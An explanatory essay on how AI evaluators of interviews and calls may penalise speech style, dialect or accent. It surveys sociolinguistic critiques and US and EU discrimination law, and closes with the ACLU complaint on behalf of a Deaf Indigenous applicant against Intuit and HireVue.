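The linguist Rosina Lippi-Green would object that these cases take the standard for granted. In *English with an Accent* (1997), she describes a "standard language ideology", a bias towards an idealised, uniform spoken language that powerful institutions impose and that draws mainly on the speech of the upper middle class. She argues that no community speaks uniformly and that linguists have no grounds for ranking one variety above another. A preference for the standard therefore reflects the status of its speakers. Employers who would never admit to rejecting someone for their origins can still reject them for how they talk.

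Lippi-Green also answers the argument from clarity. She argues that understanding takes work from both sides, and that listeners from dominant groups often refuse to do their share and then blame the speaker. Donald Rubin (1992) supported this with an experiment in which American students heard a recorded lecture while seeing a photograph of either a white or an East Asian woman. The voice was the same, but students who saw the East Asian face understood less. However, Kevin McGowan (2015) found that listeners transcribed Chinese-accented English more accurately when they saw a Chinese face, so expectations can also improve understanding.

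In *Undoing Appropriateness* (2015), Nelson Flores and Jonathan Rosa go further, arguing that listeners can hear racialised speakers (people whom others see mainly in terms of race) as deficient even when they speak just as privileged white people do. For example, American schools label some bilingual pupils "long-term English learners" even though they use two languages skilfully in everyday life. On this view, the problem is how institutions listen, so changing how people speak won't fix it.

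A name in a written transcript could trigger the same prejudice in a model that a face or voice can trigger in a person. Style tests can't detect this because they change only the wording. But Hofmann and colleagues found that models reacted to dialect even when race wasn't mentioned, so wording alone can also trigger prejudice.

Su Lin Blodgett, Solon Barocas and colleagues (2020) made a similar criticism of research on language technology. They surveyed 146 papers about "bias" for *Language (Technology) is Power* and found that the motives were often vague and the methods poorly matched to them. They ask researchers to explain what harm a system does, to whom, and why it is wrong, and to learn from the people affected. They also distinguish losing a job or other resource from being portrayed as inferior. A coaching note that tells an agent to "speak properly" could do the second kind of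 harm even if it never affects pay. The call-centre audit's flip rates don't meet the paper's standard because they don't identify anyone the changes left worse off.

But a researcher who looks only for harm to a disadvantaged group will miss some unfairness. Any agent who loses six points for a casual apology on a question about refunds, even one from a comfortable background, can fairly complain of being marked on something irrelevant. Lippi-Green's objection covers other cases, including some where style matters to the job because an institution requires its own way of speaking.

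### Should people learn the code instead?

Lisa Delpit, a Black American educator, offered a different remedy in *The Silenced Dialogue* (1988). She argued that classrooms have a "culture of power" with its own rules for talking, writing and behaving. These rules come from people who already hold power, so their children arrive knowing them. Other children learn them more easily when a teacher states them openly. Delpit criticised liberal white teachers who were reluctant to impose rules and so left Black and poor pupils to guess them. She also wanted pupils to learn that the rules are arbitrary and reflect who is in charge.

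Flores and Rosa's argument implies that mastering the code won't protect people whom listeners expect to speak badly. April Baker-Bell objects in *Linguistic Justice* (2020) that telling Black pupils to switch codes to avoid discrimination makes them responsible for other people's racism and teaches them to look down on their own language. James Gee doubted that lessons could give pupils full command of a way of speaking that others absorb at home. Delpit answered him in 1992 with accounts of Black Americans who had gained that command from their teachers.

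Delpit's strongest point is that a student with a job interview next month can't wait for employers to change. That is a good reason to teach a code, but not a good reason for an employer to demand it. Her argument also counts against unstated style penalties. A model that marks a worker down for informality when the scorecard doesn't mention it is enforcing a rule that nobody told the worker about. Delpit objected to the same thing in classrooms.

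### Ignoring style or interpreting it

A designer who wants to treat styles fairly could aim for a model that ignores style and gives the same content the same mark however a person phrases it. Alternatively, the model could interpret each answer according to the speaker's own norms. The two approaches often produce the same mark. For example, both would give a candidate who says "I think you'll find the index was missing" out of politeness full credit for knowing about the index.

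Marking a reply by its intended meaning can conflict with giving identical words the same mark when that meaning depends on a convention. Suppose a customer asks for delivery by Friday and the agent replies, "Friday will be a little difficult." Taken literally, Friday is still possible, but some speakers use such a phrase as a clear but polite refusal. A model that reads the reply literally might mark it as vague, while one that interprets it as a refusal might give it full marks. If the second model does this only for agents it classifies as Japanese, two people will get different marks for identical words.

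Nationality is a poor guide to which reading is right, and the country rankings behind such guesses have little support. Even a real difference between countries may not help. If 40 percent of agents from one country use the phrase to refuse, compared with 10 percent elsewhere, a model that treats it as a refusal from everyone in the first country will be wrong about 60 percent of them. Taking the phrase literally would be wrong for only 40 percent.

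The conversation is usually a better guide. If the customer answers "All right, Monday then", the customer understood the refusal. It also helps if the agent refused something else in the same way a minute earlier. An interviewer can ask a follow-up question, unless the interview uses a fixed set of recorded questions. A model must still have learned the convention, just as it must have learned what "it needs traced" means in Scotland, but it can apply this to the words without inferring where the speaker comes from.

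American employers also have a legal reason for caution, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids them to adjust employment test scores on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A model that added marks for indirect answers from Korean applicants could well break that rule.

### Neutral rules with unequal effects in American law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans workplace discrimination on those same five grounds. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the ban covers some rules that look neutral. The company had required a school diploma and test scores that excluded many more Black workers than white ones, without showing that either was related to the work. Lawyers call such an effect disparate impact, and Congress added the doctrine to the statute in 1991.

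A claim has up to three stages. If a model marks down hedged interview answers, a rejected woman would first have to show that this practice excludes women disproportionately. A common rule of thumb is that a group's pass rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If 50 percent of men and 38 percent of women pass, the ratio is 76 percent, which is low enough to raise suspicion. The employer could then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if that defense succeeded, she could win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory method that meets its needs, perhaps scoring a list of the points made in each answer instead of the original wording.

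Title VII doesn't protect a style as such, and it doesn't cover social class. A casual speaker who can't connect the penalty to a protected group has no claim under it, even if their style is irrelevant to the job.

Courts have dealt more with accent than with register. Manuel Fragante, an immigrant from the Philippines, had the highest score of 721 people on a written test for clerks in Honolulu, but the city turned him down after an interview because of his accent. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1989, ruling that accent can justify a rejection only when it materially interferes with job performance, and that this job involved constant contact with the public. In *Voices of America*, the legal scholar Mari Matsuda (1991) proposed a more demanding test, in which courts would ask what level of communication the job requires, whether the employer assessed the candidate's speech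 fairly, whether unprejudiced listeners could understand it, and what adjustments would be reasonable. An employer could apply the same four questions to a model evaluator.

The federal government has retreated from disparate impact. In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, announced that it would end investigations based solely on disparate impact, according to a letter from the Democratic congressman Bobby Scott to the agency's chair. The Justice Department concluded in a June 2026 opinion that the longstanding guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law, according to FindLaw. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* explains that the opinion treats selection procedures as "presumptively job-related" and would allow claims only against those with "no plausible job-relatedness". Former agency officials say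 this contradicts both the statute and Supreme Court precedent. Under the opinion's standard, almost any employer could defend a preference for direct answers by saying that the job involves communication.

The four-fifths rule comes from federal guidelines of 1978, which the EEOC also plans to withdraw. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The law firm Ogletree Deakins writes that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026, effective January 2027. Today's General Counsel's *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority* adds that the plans include the 1980 guidelines on national origin, which are especially relevant to style because they warn that rejecting people for a foreign accent or for not communicating well in English may be discriminatory.

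The statute remains in force when guidelines are withdrawn, and workers can still sue. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) describes the leading case, *Mobley v. Workday*, in which applicants allege that a vendor's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. In June 2026, the court let one disability claim proceed on the theory that the tools treat employment gaps, which can result from medical leave, as a stand-in for disability. A claim that hedging or indirectness acts as a stand-in for sex or national origin would be structured similarly, but the court has not ruled on one.

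Since January 2026, Illinois's discrimination law has expressly covered employers' use of AI and required them to tell applicants about that use. A Texas law that took effect on the same day covers only intentional discrimination, so it would not cover an accidental style penalty.

### Do New York City's audits cover style?

New York City's bias audit rules don't directly cover style penalties. The city's law, in effect since 2023, requires employers to audit automated tools for hiring or promotion and to notify candidates, as HR Dive notes. Auditors must compare groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the share of each group that scores above the overall median and divides it by the share in the highest-scoring group. If 55 percent of men and 44 percent of women score above the median, the ratio for women is 0.8.

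A penalty for hedging might contribute to that figure, but the audit wouldn't identify the penalty as the cause. It would also miss a penalty that affected women and men equally. The rules don't require an auditor to rewrite answers in another style or to compare applicants with and without disabilities, and the law sets no minimum ratio for a tool.

### The position in the European Union

EU law calls the equivalent concept indirect discrimination. It occurs when an apparently neutral criterion would put people of a certain sex, ethnic origin, religion, age, disability or sexual orientation at a particular disadvantage. The employer can justify the criterion by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Because the criterion must be necessary, a company that shows its agents must be clear might still fail to justify requiring them to avoid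 contractions.

The aim can be broader than the daily tasks of the job. In *Groener* (1989), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, allowed Ireland to require some knowledge of Irish from a Dutch art teacher who would have taught mainly in English. The court accepted promoting Irish as a legitimate policy, as long as the requirement was proportionate. The case concerned free movement between member states, but it suggests that a court may accept a language rule for reasons other than efficiency.

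The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include those used for recruitment, promotion and monitoring performance, according to ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Many tools that score interviews or calls should therefore qualify. Their developers will have to check their data for possible bias, and employers will have to inform workers and arrange human oversight.

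Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules on indirect discrimination already apply, but employers don't yet have to carry out the Act's high-risk checks. Even when they do, the Act won't specifically require a test for register or directness.

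An employer also needs data on ethnicity to test whether a style penalty falls on an ethnic group, and EU privacy law restricts that data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus widened the legal basis for processing data to detect certain biases, which should make such tests easier.

### The complaint about an interview at Intuit

In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union filed a *Complaint of Discrimination* with the EEOC and the Colorado Civil Rights Division against Intuit, which makes tax software, and HireVue, which supplies video interviews. The complaint concerns D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent. She had worked for Intuit over several tax seasons, received bonuses every year and become a lead who supported about 400 tax associates. In 2024, she applied for promotion to seasonal manager and had to record answers to about a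 dozen questions on HireVue's platform.

According to the complaint, D.K. asked for human captioning, and Intuit told her the software had subtitles. She could not find a way to turn them on and had to rely on less accurate captions from her web browser. Intuit rejected her in August. The next month she received an email advising her to give "more concise and direct answers", to project confidence and to "practice active listening".

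The ACLU alleges that speech-recognition software probably garbled D.K.'s answers before an AI system scored them, and that such software also works less well for Indigenous speakers of English. It cites a study in which several systems got half the words wrong on average for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. It also describes an earlier incident in which Intuit's software misrecognized D.K.'s speech on customer calls and reported that she was departing from her script. Intuit then moved her to text chat.

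Both companies told HR Dive that the complaint was entirely without merit. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, said Intuit had not used HireVue's AI-based assessment. Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If Friedman is right, the allegation about automated scoring fails, but the allegation about captions doesn't depend on whether Intuit used the assessment.

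It is also unclear who wrote the feedback. D.K. believed HireVue's software had generated it, based on the return address and generic wording. In her account, published by the ACLU of Oklahoma, she also blames "the people interpreting the HireVue results". The complaint includes no transcript or score from the interview. A bad transcript, a question she misread in the captions or a preference for brief, direct answers could each explain a low rating, but only the last would be a style penalty.

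Clear communication is a reasonable requirement for a manager. But Intuit had years of evidence about how D.K. communicated with colleagues and customers, and the complaint describes that evidence as consistently good. Intuit should have given it more weight than a dozen recorded answers.

D.K.'s disability claims may also be stronger than her race claim. The complaint bases the Title VII claim on disparate impact, which the EEOC no longer investigates on its own. The Americans with Disabilities Act prohibits selection criteria that screen out an individual because of a disability unless they are job-related and necessary, so she doesn't need statistics about a group. The same rule could protect people whose speech is unusually direct. In October 2026, the ACLU filed a complaint in California about another vendor, Criteria Corporation. The ACLU's announcement (2026) quotes autistic advocate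 Colin Killick, who says employers routinely reject qualified autistic people for things like not making small talk.

No ruling, settlement or lawsuit in D.K.'s case appears to be public as of early December 2026. Her co-counsel, Public Justice, describes the allegations on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, but gives no outcome. Federal law bars the EEOC from making charges public, so the agency could still be investigating or could have closed the case without announcing it.
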